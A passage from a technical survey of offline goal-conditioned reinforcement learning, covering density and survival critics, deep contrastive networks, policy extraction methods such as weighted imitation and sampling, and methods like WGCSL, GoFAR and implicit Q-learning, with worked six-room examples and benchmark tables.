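where g is a random state from the log and the program holds m(s′, a′, g) fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives the recursion for C-learning's odds, so the six-room values are again 1.5 for "to B" and 0 for "to F".

Contrastive learning represents the logarithm of the ratio as an inner product of two vectors, while successor-measure methods usually represent the ratio itself this way. Goals one step away can have ratios in the thousands and distant goals ratios near 1, so the nearby goals dominate a squared error. Taking the logarithm narrows this gap.

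### Fitting the density itself

If goals have few dimensions, a learner can skip the classifier and fit p(g | s, a) directly. The usual tool is a normalising flow, an invertible network that maps states to points of a standard bell curve. In one dimension the density of x is

p(x) = p₀(f(x)) × |df/dx|,

where p₀ is the bell curve and f is the network. If f(x) = (x − 3)/2, the density at x = 3 is 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20, the peak of a bell curve centred on 3 and twice as wide as the standard one. In higher dimensions, each layer splits its input in two, leaves the first half alone, and shifts and rescales the second half by amounts that a network computes from the first. The first half is still available afterwards, so the layer is easy to invert, and the change in volume follows from the scales alone. They are a different kind of model from the flow policies that Koirala and Fleming train.

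Training raises the log-density of relabelled goals given their states and actions, and it needs no negative examples. This gives a Monte Carlo estimate, so on the six-room log it would assign room E a density of 0 after either action in room A, just as counting does.

Schroecker and Isbell combine such a model with a bootstrapped critic because both tend to underestimate value. The density model has a limited horizon, and the critic may never be trained on a reward. They therefore use the larger of the two estimates at the next state as the bootstrapping target. In the six-room example, the density model learns from run 2 that "to E" leads to E, and bootstrapping carries this value back to room A.

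Flows have improved since then. Ghugare and Eysenbach (2025), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Continuous Control*, trained one network to estimate both p(g | s, a) and the background rate p(g). They tested it online in three ant mazes, where the agent used p(g) to pick goals it had rarely reached. Averaged over the mazes, its final success rate was higher than that of a contrastive agent, even though the contrastive agent practised on the test goals. Their offline results on 45 OGBench tasks come from goal-conditioned cloning with a flow as the policy, which does not estimate future states. The clone beat its Gaussian counterpart on 40 of the tasks. *QHyer* (2026) fits a flow to p(g | s, a) offline to obtain the behaviour policy's Q-value, then conditions a transformer on that value.

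The evidence favours classifiers when goals are high-dimensional. A density model, one of the baselines in the contrastive study, did best of all the methods on the ant maze, where the goal was a pair of coordinates, but did poorly with camera images. A density model's output grows with the size of the state, while the classifier always outputs one number.

### Very deep networks

Reinforcement learning has usually relied on networks of two to five layers because deeper ones rarely helped, but contrastive critics are an exception. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents online in ten simulated environments, increasing the depth of the policy and both encoders together from 4 to 64 layers. Each block of four layers adds its output to its input, which keeps very deep networks trainable. They scored agents by the number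 of steps, out of 1,000, spent near the goal.

The deeper networks scored 2 to 5 times higher than 4-layer networks on robot-arm tasks, more than 20 times higher in long ant mazes and more than 50 times higher on humanoid robot tasks. The deep contrastive agents beat all the other methods in 8 of the 10 environments. Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers in one ant maze and 64 in a humanoid maze. With a 4-layer network the humanoid threw itself towards the goal, while with 16 layers it walked there. In the humanoid maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers in the encoders, but the policy network was kept at 512 because its loss exploded early in training at greater depth.

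Adding depth also took fewer parameters than adding width. Wang and colleagues compared the two in three environments, and in all three a network with 8 layers of 256 units beat the widest 4-layer networks. Even a network with 32 layers of 256 units has only about 2 million parameters, against 35 million for 4 layers of 2,048. Bootstrapping methods such as TD3 with hindsight replay either did not improve or got worse beyond 4 layers.

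Some of the benefit of depth might come from better exploration, which an offline learner cannot use. To separate exploration from learning, Wang and colleagues had one agent collect all the data while a deep learner and a shallow learner trained on it without acting. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the collector was shallow, both did badly. Depth therefore helps a network learn from good data, but cannot make up for data that cover little of the environment.

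This result suggests that depth should also help on a log with good coverage, but Wang and colleagues found little evidence of it. In preliminary offline runs on OGBench, networks of depth 4 often had the highest success rate, and neither deepening only the critic nor changing the initialisation altered this. Like offline learners, the learners in the collector experiment never acted, but they kept receiving new data from an agent that was improving. Nobody has yet shown which differences between the two settings matter, and large gains from depth have been shown only online.

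### Predicting the time of arrival

All the estimators so far predict where the agent will be at a random later time. *SVL* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts when the agent will first reach the goal, using survival analysis, the branch of statistics that models the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure.

Let T be the number of steps the agent takes before the step that reaches the goal. With a step penalty that spares the step on which the agent arrives, the agent still receives −1 at step t exactly when T is greater than t, so

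V(s, g) = −Σₜ γᵗ × P(T > t), with t running over 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The probabilities P(T > t) form the survival function. Suppose a single memoryless policy produced a large six-room log and went from B to C or E equally often. After "to B" in room A, the agent has not reached E on the first step. It reaches E on the second step half the time and otherwise stays in C forever. The survival function is therefore 1 at first and 0.5 afterwards, and the value is −(1 + 0.5 × 9) = −5.5. Going to F has a value of −10. Since 1 − 0.1 × 5.5 = 0.45, the value of −5.5 is the same estimate as before on a different scale.

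The network learns the hazard h(t), the probability of arriving at step t if the agent has not arrived earlier. Here the hazard is 0, then 0.5, then 0. The survival function is the product of the terms 1 − h up to step t. Training maximises the probability of the recorded runs, which contribute in two ways:

- a run that reached g at step τ contributes h(τ) × (1 − h(0)) × … × (1 − h(τ − 1));
- a run that stopped at step c without reaching g contributes (1 − h(0)) × … × (1 − h(c)).

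Statisticians call a run that ends before reaching the goal right-censored, like the record of a patient who was still alive when a study ended. A long recording that never reaches a goal is therefore evidence about that goal. The network groups time steps into bins that start short and grow longer, so a small output can cover thousands of steps. Because the method uses no bootstrapping, it would find from the three runs of the actual six-room log that neither action in room A ever leads to E.

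Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues compared the survival critic with a contrastive one on OGBench's offline maze logs. They paired both critics with the same kind of policy, so only the critic differed, and averaged each score over four training runs.

| Maze | Contrastive, OGBench's own run | Contrastive, rerun | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| Ant, large | 83 | 89 | 91 |
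| Ant, giant | 16 | 50 | 43 |
| Humanoid, medium | 60 | 62 | 88 |
| Humanoid, large | 24 | 42 | 66 |
| Humanoid, giant | 3 | 7 | 45 |

The survival critic is clearly better for the humanoid. The paper describes it as at least matching the contrastive critic elsewhere, but it does worse in the giant ant maze. Rerunning the contrastive method in a new codebase raised its score in that maze from 16 to 50, a larger change than the difference between the critics.

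In the giant humanoid maze, the survival critic reached 81% and a bootstrapped critic reached 12%, both with a two-level policy that picks intermediate goals. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that accumulate as bootstrapping passes values back over thousands of steps. On logs made of short runs, several of which the agent has to combine, the bootstrapped critic did better in the large ant maze, with 67% against 31%.

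### Arriving, staying and falling over

Training an agent only to reach its goal early does not teach it to slow down as it arrives. This hardly matters on OGBench, where an attempt ends on success, but it does for a robot that must stop at its goal. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) trained a survival critic online. With a network depth of 32 layers, a humanoid reached its goal in every attempt but spent almost no time there, because it lunged at the target and fell.

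To fix this, they redefine arrival as matching a sequence of k consecutive goals. During policy training all k goals are the same state, so the agent counts as arrived only once it has stayed there for k steps. With k = 32, the humanoid slowed down as it approached the goal and spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps there.

Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues compared 32-layer survival agents with contrastive agents of up to 64 layers in 12 environments. The survival agents did substantially better in 7, including every ant maze, where they spent two to four times as long at the goal. They did worse on one task, in which random exploration seldom brought the arm into contact with the cube. In a maze enlarged fourfold in each dimension, after a billion steps of data, the survival agent succeeded in over 80% of attempts and the contrastive agent in under 30%. The researchers attribute the difference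 to the contrastive loss, which pushes the vectors of different states apart even when the states are similar. The experiments support this explanation, but they compare whole agents and so don't isolate the effect of the loss.

Contrastive critics make a different error when a fall ends the episode. Suppose a robot reaches its goal on the next step, falls, and the recording stops. With γ = 0.9, its discounted time at the goal is 0.1. But positive examples for that action can only come from the rest of the recording, which contains only the goal, so the critic learns a density of 1.0, the same as for a robot that stays at the goal forever. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) traces this overestimate to missing survival mass, the share of the future in which the agent is no longer running. Survival critics also need a correction, because their loss treats a run that ended in a fall like one that only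 stopped early. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues suggest modelling failure as a second event that competes with arrival, but leave this to future work.

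## Using the estimates to choose actions

Policy extraction is the step that turns a critic's scores into a policy for choosing actions. In the six rooms, the simplest way to do this is to score every move and take the best. Suppose room A has a third door that nobody in the log ever opened. A neural network returns a score for any input, so it also scores this door, although no training example has pushed that score up or down. If the score for goal E is 0.6, the agent will choose the door over "to B", whose correct score is 0.45, even though the door may lead to a dead end.

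Such errors don't cancel, because maximising picks out the largest overestimates. If 100 untried actions are all worthless and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest score will be about 0.5 on average, which again beats 0.45. An agent that could act would try the door and correct its critic, but an offline learner can't. When actions are continuous, as a robot's motor torques are, nearly every action is untried, since a log seldom contains more than one action for any exact state. The usual extraction procedures therefore keep the policy close to the logged behaviour while they raise its score.

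### Three procedures

Weighted imitation trains a clone on the logged actions but counts the better ones more heavily:

maximise E[ exp(α × (Q(s, a, g) − V(s, g))) × log π(a | s, g) ].

Here a is the logged action, V(s, g) is the value of the state, and Q − V is the action's advantage. With α = 0 this is plain cloning, and a larger α concentrates the policy on the actions with the highest advantages. The exponential comes from maximising the average advantage minus 1/α times the KL divergence from the behaviour policy β, a trade-off set out in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026). The exact solution is proportional to β(a | s) × exp(α × (Q − V)), and imitation with the exponential weights approximates it.

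Gradient ascent with an imitation penalty, which papers call DDPG+BC, trains the policy directly on the critic:

maximise E[ Q(s, a_π, g) + λ × log π(a | s, g) ],

where a_π is the policy's own action and a is again the logged one. The program works out how the critic's score changes as a_π changes, and moves the policy uphill. The second term pulls it back towards the log, more strongly when λ is large.

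The third procedure involves no further training. The agent draws N candidate actions from a clone, scores each with the critic and takes the best:

action = the aᵢ with the highest Q(s, aᵢ, g), for a₁, …, a_N drawn from the clone.

Suppose a robot's log contains throttle settings of 0.2 and 0.4 equally often in some state, and the critic's score rises by 5 for each unit of throttle. With α = 2, weighted imitation centres a Gaussian policy on 0.376, and no value of α can move the centre above 0.4. Gradient ascent with a Gaussian of width 1 settles at 0.5 when λ = 25 and at 1.3 when λ = 5, both above any setting in the log. Sampling four candidates from a clone that reproduces both settings, and keeping the one the critic scores highest, gives 0.4 with probability 15/16. Whether a throttle of 0.5 improves on the logged settings or causes a crash depends on whether the critic is still accurate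 at 0.5.

Sampling also limits how far the agent's behaviour can differ from the clone's, because the agent can only choose an action that the clone has proposed. With N candidates, its probability of choosing any action is at most N times the clone's. This limit also applies to excellent actions that the clone rarely proposes. If the clone proposes such an action 1% of the time, 16 candidates include it in only 15% of decisions.

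With a contrastive critic, the weights in weighted imitation are proportional to Qᵅ, because the contrastive score is the logarithm of Q plus a term that is the same for every action. With random goals, the resulting policy is proportional to β × Qᵅ, the formula Frans and colleagues obtained by exaggerating the effect of the goal. With geometric goals from later in the same run, good actions are already over-represented in the examples in proportion to Q, so the policy is proportional to β × Q¹⁺ᵅ.

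If each training goal comes from the same run as its state, a policy trained by weighted imitation or gradient ascent, like a plain clone, is never trained on room A with goal E, even if the critic scores both moves correctly. Sampling avoids this because the critic scores the clone's proposed actions for the state and goal the agent actually faces, but the clone still has to propose "to B".

### What offline comparisons found

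Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) ran the fullest comparison of the three procedures in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, with 15,488 runs over eight environments. They trained each critic separately, extracted policies from it in all three ways, and varied the amounts of data for the critic and for the policy. Averaged over all amounts of data, gradient ascent matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of the 16 goal-conditioned settings.

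| Task and critic | Weighted imitation | Gradient ascent | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze, implicit Q-learning | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Large ant maze, contrastive | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Robot arm from images, implicit Q-learning | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| Robot arm from images, contrastive | 13 | 16 | 15 |

The only exception is in the third row. In the maze, the contrastive critic looks much worse than the other critic with weighted imitation, but the two look equal with gradient ascent. Park and colleagues conclude that extraction often matters more than how the critic learns.

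They give three reasons why weighted imitation lags. It can't choose actions outside the range of the logged ones, as in the throttle example. A few examples can also dominate training, since an example with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e², so the policy overfits to a few steps. Finally, every weight is positive, so a flexible network that has seen each state only once can lower its loss by copying every action, good or bad. They advise against ever using weighted imitation.

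That advice is based on policies whose action distribution has a single peak, and on a penalty strength tuned separately for each setting. Both conditions matter in later work. In *Transitive RL*, Park and colleagues use gradient ascent by default but switch to sampling for long button puzzles, because the data there often contain several quite different actions for the same situation. A flow policy trained to imitate the data can generate all of these actions, and the critic's estimates are used to choose one.

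Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that a critic should never train the policy when the dataset is fixed. An improved policy collects no new data, so nothing corrects the critic's mistakes. They train a flow policy by behavioural cloning, freeze it, and use a separately trained critic to choose among the actions it proposes. They test this method on 30 OGBench tasks, with goals that contain only the relevant coordinates.

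| Environment | Clone alone | Policy trained with implicit Q-learning | Frozen clone, implicit Q-learning picks | Frozen clone, plain Q-learning picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, large | 25 | 31 | 34 | 41 |
| Humanoid maze, medium | 7 | 19 | 50 | 33 |
| Ant with a ball | 15 | 78 | 93 | 89 |
| Two cubes | 6 | 67 | 79 | 61 |
| Scene with several objects | 31 | 64 | 71 | 58 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 4 | 1 | 28 | 84 | 87 |

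Sampling raises implicit Q-learning's average over the six environments from 48 to 68. Plain Q-learning has no protection against overrating untried actions and still averages 61, which makes sense if the clone rarely proposes such actions.

The experiment gives stronger evidence for sampling several actions than for freezing the policy. On the button puzzle, the policy trained with the critic scored 32 when it produced one action, but up to 72 when it proposed several and the critic chose among them. The frozen clone's best score was 78. Most of the gain therefore comes from choosing among actions at test time, and the 6-point difference between the two policies is smaller than either standard deviation (11 and 8 points).

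The number of candidates needs tuning too. On the task with two cubes, the success rate was 5% with one candidate, 77% with four and 62% with 32. Adding candidates brings in better actions, but also more actions that the critic overrates. Tuning this number requires no retraining, and choosing among 32 candidates took less than a millisecond.

Lin and colleagues also measured how far critic-trained policies drift, using the share of their actions that fall outside a region holding about 95% of a clone's actions. This share was 7% for a clone, 17% for gradient ascent and 31% for weighted imitation. Weighted imitation only copies logged actions, but it can still leave the region by copying rare ones more often, because the region covers the clone's usual actions and not the whole log.

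Weighted imitation is still useful when actions are discrete or the critic is accurate only at logged actions, because it doesn't need the critic's derivative. Choi and colleagues also found that on two logs of expert running and hopping, it kept a high return at a setting where a gradient-trained policy failed, although the same setting doesn't necessarily change both policies by the same amount. The evidence favours gradient ascent for a robot with smooth controls and logged actions that cluster around one good action, and sampling from a flow or diffusion clone for mixed logs.

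None of the procedures guarantees good actions in states outside the log. Park and colleagues let trained agents continue learning from new experience and measured how closely their actions matched an expert's. Accuracy often stayed flat in logged states but improved in the states the agents visited. One remedy that takes little compute adjusts each action just before the agent takes it, from a to a + c × ∇Q, where ∇Q is the direction in which the critic's score rises fastest and c is a small step size. This improved results on many of their eight tasks.

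### Improving once on the logged behaviour

Combining any of the three procedures with a critic that estimates the logged behaviour's future-state density gives one-step improvement, which estimates the density once and then improves on the behaviour once. The critic's training uses only logged actions. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts one-step improvement with actor-critic methods, which alternate between updating the critic and the policy, so the critic must soon score actions the log doesn't contain.

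In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) showed that this simple recipe beat the published results of iterative methods on a large portion of D4RL, then the standard benchmark of offline tasks with rewards. They attribute the iterative methods' weaker results to noisy value estimates for policies that differ from the one that produced the log, and to repeated optimisation, which magnifies the noise. They also suspect that the benchmark's environments and logged behaviour suited a single step of policy improvement.

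*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points out that a single greedy step is not guaranteed to reach the best policy. How far it falls short depends on what the logged agents did later in their runs. In the building with the corridor, a greedy step takes the long way round because the logged agents turned the wrong way at B half the time. If they had turned the right way nine times in ten, the route through B would score 0.81, and a longer route could not beat it.

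Results on OGBench are consistent with this. The critic in *Transitive RL* can either average over logged behaviour or favour the best of it. Park and colleagues found that averaging worked well in the medium humanoid maze and the scene with several objects, but that the giant humanoid maze required favouring the best behaviour. Routes there take thousands of steps, so the logged behaviour has many more chances to go wrong.

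Another option is to keep one critic and take several smaller extraction steps, each anchored to the previous policy instead of the logged data. Choi and colleagues prove that two such steps can reach policies that no single step can, whatever its size. They tested this on nine running-robot tasks with ordinary rewards. With a strong anchor, one policy scored 67 on average and a chain of four scored 69. With a looser anchor, the scores were 42 and 80.

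The chain's advantage more likely comes from its first policy than from the re-anchoring. The first policy takes a smaller step and stays closer to the log, which matters because it supplies the actions for the critic's bootstrapping. The critic in these experiments was therefore not a pure estimate of logged behaviour. The re-anchoring probably isn't the cause, because the average score rose by 0.7 points when all the later policies were anchored to the first one.

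### Prediction or reward maximisation?

One-step improvement is partly learning from data and partly reward maximisation. The critic estimates what followed the logged actions, and researchers can check its estimates against held-out runs. The extraction step then chooses actions that maximise those estimates. Because the density the critic estimates equals the Q-function for the arrival reward, a reinforcement learning researcher would call the whole procedure one round of policy improvement.

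Some maximising is unavoidable, since an agent must prefer some actions to others to pursue a goal. In practice, the methods differ in whether the maximising feeds back into the estimates. In one-step improvement it does not, and training never estimates where the new policy will go. Once the critic's targets include the new policy's actions, its values describe behaviour that may not appear in the log, so they can no longer be checked directly against held-out runs. By this criterion, a contrastive critic with sampling is prediction followed by a single choice. The goal-reaching form of C-learning is reward maximisation, even though it never computes a reward, because it draws the next action from the policy it is improving.

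Two methods from 2022 both end in weighted imitation, but the weights come from values that describe a better policy than the logged one. You therefore can't tell from the form of the final loss alone which policy a method's values describe.

### Three weights on a clone

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Goal-conditioned Supervised Learning and Its Connection to Offline RL*, start from a flaw in plain cloning. They trained a clone on a log of random movements in an open plane, and it took detours to its goals, because it had copied roundabout and direct runs with equal weight. Their method, weighted goal-conditioned supervised learning (WGCSL), multiplies the loss on each example by

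γᵏ × min(exp(A), 10) × ε(A),

where the relabelled goal lies k steps ahead and A is the advantage of the logged action for that goal.

The factor γᵏ reduces the weight of long routes. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.9 for an example that reached its goal in one step and 0.005 for one that took fifty. Because the goals are drawn at uniform offsets, this has much the same effect as drawing them at geometric offsets. The exponential is the weight from weighted imitation, capped so that no example dominates.

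The last factor, ε(A), is 1 if the advantage exceeds a threshold and 0.05 otherwise. The threshold rises during training until only the top 20% of examples keep their full weight. Yang and colleagues added this factor for logs in which several different actions lead to the same goal, because a Gaussian policy would otherwise place its mean between them. It works if one of the actions is better. For the robot that can pass a pillar equally well on either side, both actions have the same advantage, so only errors in the critic would make the factor favour one side.

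They prove that the γᵏ weight gives a tighter lower bound on a stand-in for the reward-maximising objective. This is weaker support for γᵏ than it sounds, because any weight between 0 and 1 would tighten the bound. Log-probabilities are never positive, so multiplying them by such a weight raises the total.

The experiments are more persuasive. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of ten simulated tasks, each with one expert log and one random log, and trained every method five times. The return adds 1 for every step at the goal. The average returns on the four hardest tasks were as follows.

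| Task | Expert log, plain clone | Expert log, WGCSL | Random log, plain clone | Random log, WGCSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 28.6 | 39.1 | 5.0 | 11.5 |
| Slide | 3.1 | 10.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Pick and place | 25.2 | 34.4 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| Robot hand | 0.6 | 26.7 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

WGCSL beat the plain clone on all 20 logs. Each of its three weights helped when the researchers added it alone, and the two that use the advantage helped more than γᵏ.

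WGCSL's critic learns by bootstrapping with the current policy's actions, so WGCSL is as much a reward-maximising method as hindsight experience replay. Unlike hindsight replay, it also uses imitation to keep the policy close to the logged actions. Hindsight replay without imitation matched WGCSL on some easy random logs, but on the robot hand its value estimates grew large and it scored almost nothing.

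### Copying an expert that jumps to the goal

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via f-Advantage Regression*, derive the weights from a single objective. They imagine an expert that teleports to the goal. No real agent can copy its actions, but an agent can try to spend its time in the same states. Their method, GoFAR, starts from

minimise KL( d(s; g) ‖ p(s; g) ),

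where d is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state when its goal is g, and p is the expert's share. In the six rooms, an agent that goes from A to E by the short route spends 0.1 of its discounted time in A, 0.09 in B and 0.81 in E.

If the expert's share is proportional to e^r(s; g) for some reward r, then log p is r minus a constant, and

−KL(d ‖ p) = (1 − γ) × J − constant + H(d),

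where J is the expected return and H(d) is the entropy of the visited states, a measure of how spread out they are. Matching the expert is therefore reward maximisation with a bonus for variety, and the bonus can dominate. With a reward of 1 in E, the short route scores 0.81 + 0.62 = 1.43, while an agent that somehow spread its time evenly over the six rooms would score 0.17 + 1.79 = 1.96. With a reward of 10 the scores are 8.7 and 3.5. The expert's time must be sharply concentrated on the goal, and in practice Ma and colleagues place all of it there.

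An offline learner can't observe where a new policy would go, so they replace the objective with a lower bound that refers to the log:

E_d[ log( p(s; g) / o(s; g) ) ] − D( d(s, a; g) ‖ o(s, a; g) ),

where o is the log's share of each state, or of each state and action, and D is a divergence such as chi-squared. The logarithm acts as a reward, R(s; g), which is high in states that are more common for the expert than in the log. A classifier that distinguishes goal states from logged states estimates it, much as a contrastive critic estimates a density ratio. The divergence keeps the policy close to the log.

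The next step avoids simulating the policy altogether. Instead of searching over policies, Ma and colleagues search over the visit shares d, subject to a bookkeeping rule: the visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Attaching a price V(s; g) to each of these constraints gives the dual problem, which for the chi-squared divergence and predictable moves is

minimise (1 − γ) × E[ V(s₀; g) ] + ½ × E_log[ (R(s; g) + γ × V(s′; g) − V(s; g) + 1)² ].

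Every term needs only starting states s₀ and logged steps from s to s′. No policy appears, so V can finish training before the policy starts. The policy then imitates the logged actions with the weight

w = max(0, R(s; g) + γ × V(s′; g) − V(s; g) + 1),

which equals the ratio of the best policy's visits to the log's visits. An advantage of 0.5 gives a weight of 1.5, and an advantage of −1 or less removes the action completely. These weights avoid two of the weaknesses of the exponential ones. Advantages of 10 and 2 give weights of 11 and 3, instead of a ratio of about 3,000, and bad actions can have a weight of zero. When Ma and colleagues used the KL divergence, which leads to exponential weights, training became numerically unstable and failed.

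GoFAR also needs no relabelling because of this ratio. Multiplying the visits in the log by w gives the visits of the best policy, so the clone trains as if that policy had produced all the data. Hindsight labels only approximate this, because what a run later reached is generally not the goal the best policy would have been pursuing. The examples still need goals, so the program attaches random ones if nobody recorded any.

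Ma and colleagues prove that GoFAR's shortfall from the best regularised policy is at most

2RM / (1 − γ)² × √( ln(|Π| / δ) / N ),

with probability 1 − δ. Here R is the largest reward, M the largest weight, |Π| the number of policies under consideration and N the size of the log. The bound shrinks as the log grows, and earlier weighted-cloning methods had no such result. It says little about logs of practical size, though. With γ = 0.98, M = 10, a logarithm of 20 and a million steps, the bound is 224, and the largest possible return is 50.

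The GoFAR experiments used six simulated tasks, each with a log of a million steps. Two logs came from random actions, and the other four mixed in 10% expert data. The table gives discounted returns averaged over ten runs. Actionable Models is a bootstrapping method that keeps its value estimates low, and DDPG is the critic-trained policy from hindsight experience replay.

| Task | GoFAR | WGCSL | Plain clone | Actionable Models | DDPG with hindsight |
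|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 28.2 | 21.9 | 20.9 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
| Pick and place | 19.7 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 18.4 | 16.8 |
| Push | 18.2 | 14.7 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| Slide | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Robot hand | 11.5 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Turn a valve | 9.3 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 |

GoFAR's lead is statistically significant on the pushing, hand and valve tasks. The version of WGCSL in this table leaves out the top-20% weight and computes the advantage differently from the original, so the comparison is less fair than it looks. Removing hindsight labels made the other methods much worse, but adding them to GoFAR changed nothing. A version of GoFAR with a plain success-or-failure reward instead of the classifier did slightly worse than GoFAR but still better than the other methods.

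GoFAR learned to turn a valve with a real three-fingered robot from 400,000 random steps, about 15 hours of data. On average, it came within 10 degrees of the requested angle. Most of the other methods never learned to turn the valve.

Because V doesn't depend on actions, Ma and colleagues could also train it on one robot's pushing data and use it to plan intermediate positions for another robot arm. On distant goals, the second arm's controller succeeded in 19% of attempts without the plan and 37% with it.

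### Matching without a classifier

GoFAR's classifier is a weak point, because the value function inherits its mistakes and no new data corrects them. Sikchi, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *Score Models for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, remove it. Their method, SMORe, matches the policy's visits to the logged steps that arrive at a goal, and it mixes the whole log into both sides of the match, so that the comparison still works if few logged steps arrive anywhere useful. The dual of this problem trains one function S(s, a, g) with three terms:

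- one raises S on steps that arrive at the goal;
- one lowers S on the actions that the current policy would take;
- one penalises the squared difference between S at one step and γ times S at the next.

The first two terms resemble contrastive learning, and the third passes information between steps as bootstrapping does. Sikchi and colleagues argue that this combines the strengths of both, since a contrastive critic alone supports only a single greedy improvement on the logged behaviour. They report that SMORe clearly outperforms earlier methods on robot-arm, robot-hand and locomotion tasks, and that its performance drops less as the log covers fewer goals. However, S is not a probability, so a user can't check it the way they can check a contrastive critic's odds.

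## Learning the best achievable value instead

GoFAR and SMORe score actions by what a better policy than the logged one could achieve. Most reward-maximising methods do this more simply, using the Bellman update with the best next action. In the six-room log, this update gives "A, to B" a value of 0.9 for goal E instead of 0.45.

Using the value of the best next action brings back the problem of the third door in room A, which nobody in the log ever opened. If the critic overestimates the value of opening that door, the update passes the error back to every state that leads to A.

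### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, estimate the best next action without ever scoring an action that the log lacks. Their method trains a critic Q(s, a, g) and a separate state value V(s, g). The goal-conditioned version minimises two losses:

L_V = E[ w(u) × u² ], where u = Q(s, a, g) − V(s, g), and w(u) is κ if u is positive and 1 − κ otherwise;

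L_Q = E[ (r + γ × V(s′, g) − Q(s, a, g))² ], where r is 1 − γ if s′ is the goal and 0 otherwise.

Every s, a and s′ comes from a logged step, and g is a relabelled goal. The number κ (kappa) controls how optimistic V is. With κ = 0.5, the first loss is an ordinary squared error, and V becomes the average score of the logged actions. With κ = 0.9, the loss weights squared errors nine times as heavily when V is too low as when it is too high, so V settles near the top of the logged scores. Statisticians call the result an expectile and the fitting method expectile regression.

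In room B with goal E, the log contains "to C", worth 0, and "to E", worth 1, equally often. V then minimises ½κ(1 − V)² + ½(1 − κ)V², which gives V = κ. The second loss passes this value back to room A, where "to B" is worth 0.9 × κ.

| κ | V in room B, goal E | Q of "A, to B", goal E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| limit as κ approaches 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

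A little optimism can be enough to change how the critic ranks two routes. In the building where F opens onto a long corridor, the averaging critic valued the corridor at 0.48 and the short route at 0.45. Any κ above 0.53 reverses that ranking.

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V never exceeds the best value that logged actions can achieve, and approaches it as κ approaches 1. At a practical κ, the gap depends on how often the log contains the best actions. If only one move in a hundred from room B went to E, V would be 0.08 at κ = 0.9 and 0.5 at κ = 0.99. The gap also compounds along a route. With ten forks in a row, each with one correct branch and one dead end, both equally common in the log, κ = 0.9 multiplies the value by 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, while plain averaging multiplies it by 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.

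V is a separate network so that the method can favour good actions without also favouring lucky transitions. An expectile taken directly over the Bellman targets would favour both. With separate networks, V estimates an expectile only over actions, and Q averages over the transitions that can follow each one.

The original method ends with weighted imitation, and the policy does not affect the value estimates. Maximisation still feeds back into those estimates, because each Q is fitted to an optimistic V. The method therefore counts as reward maximisation by the criterion used for one-step improvement, even though training never evaluates an action outside the dataset.

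A high κ also biases V towards the critic's overestimates. Suppose the logged actions in a state are all equally good, but the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The 0.9-expectile of those scores is then about 0.17 too high. The estimate one step earlier includes nine tenths of that excess plus a new error of about the same size. If this happened at every step, the total would approach 0.17 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.7, on a scale where no true value exceeds 1. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) notes that the best κ often depends on the task and the dataset, which makes it hard to tune without running the policy.

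### Errors that add up over the horizon

Optimism is only one source of error in bootstrapping. Any one-step method fits each estimate to the estimate one step later, so on a 3,000-step route, errors in the 2,999 later estimates all affect the first.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether enough data would eliminate these errors. They took four of OGBench's hardest tasks: a giant humanoid maze, two large button puzzles and a task with eight cubes. For each they generated up to a billion steps, about a thousand times the usual amount. To remove other difficulties, they gave the agents compact states instead of images, limited goals to the relevant coordinates, and dropped test goals that might have required extrapolation. To check that the data were good enough, they confirmed that data from the same script allowed near-perfect performance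 on versions with fewer objects.

None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks. The methods were a flow clone, implicit Q-learning, a contrastive critic, and a bootstrapped critic that trains a policy with an imitation penalty. All four failed completely on the eight-cube task, and elsewhere their scores often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but mastered none. Changes to the architecture, learning rate, batch size and several other settings did no better. Park and colleagues did not have the compute to test still larger networks with slower learning rates, so the result applies only to practical amounts of compute.

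To isolate the cause, they built an artificial task called a combination lock, which has H states in a row and two actions. In each state, the correct action moves the agent forward one state and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They trained two versions of Q-learning on data that covered the whole lock, one bootstrapping from the next state and the other from the state 64 steps later. Both versions should learn the same Q-values, but at H = 4,096 the 64-step version needs 64 updates in sequence instead of 4,096. As H grew, the one-step version's performance fell faster, and its Q-values were less accurate.

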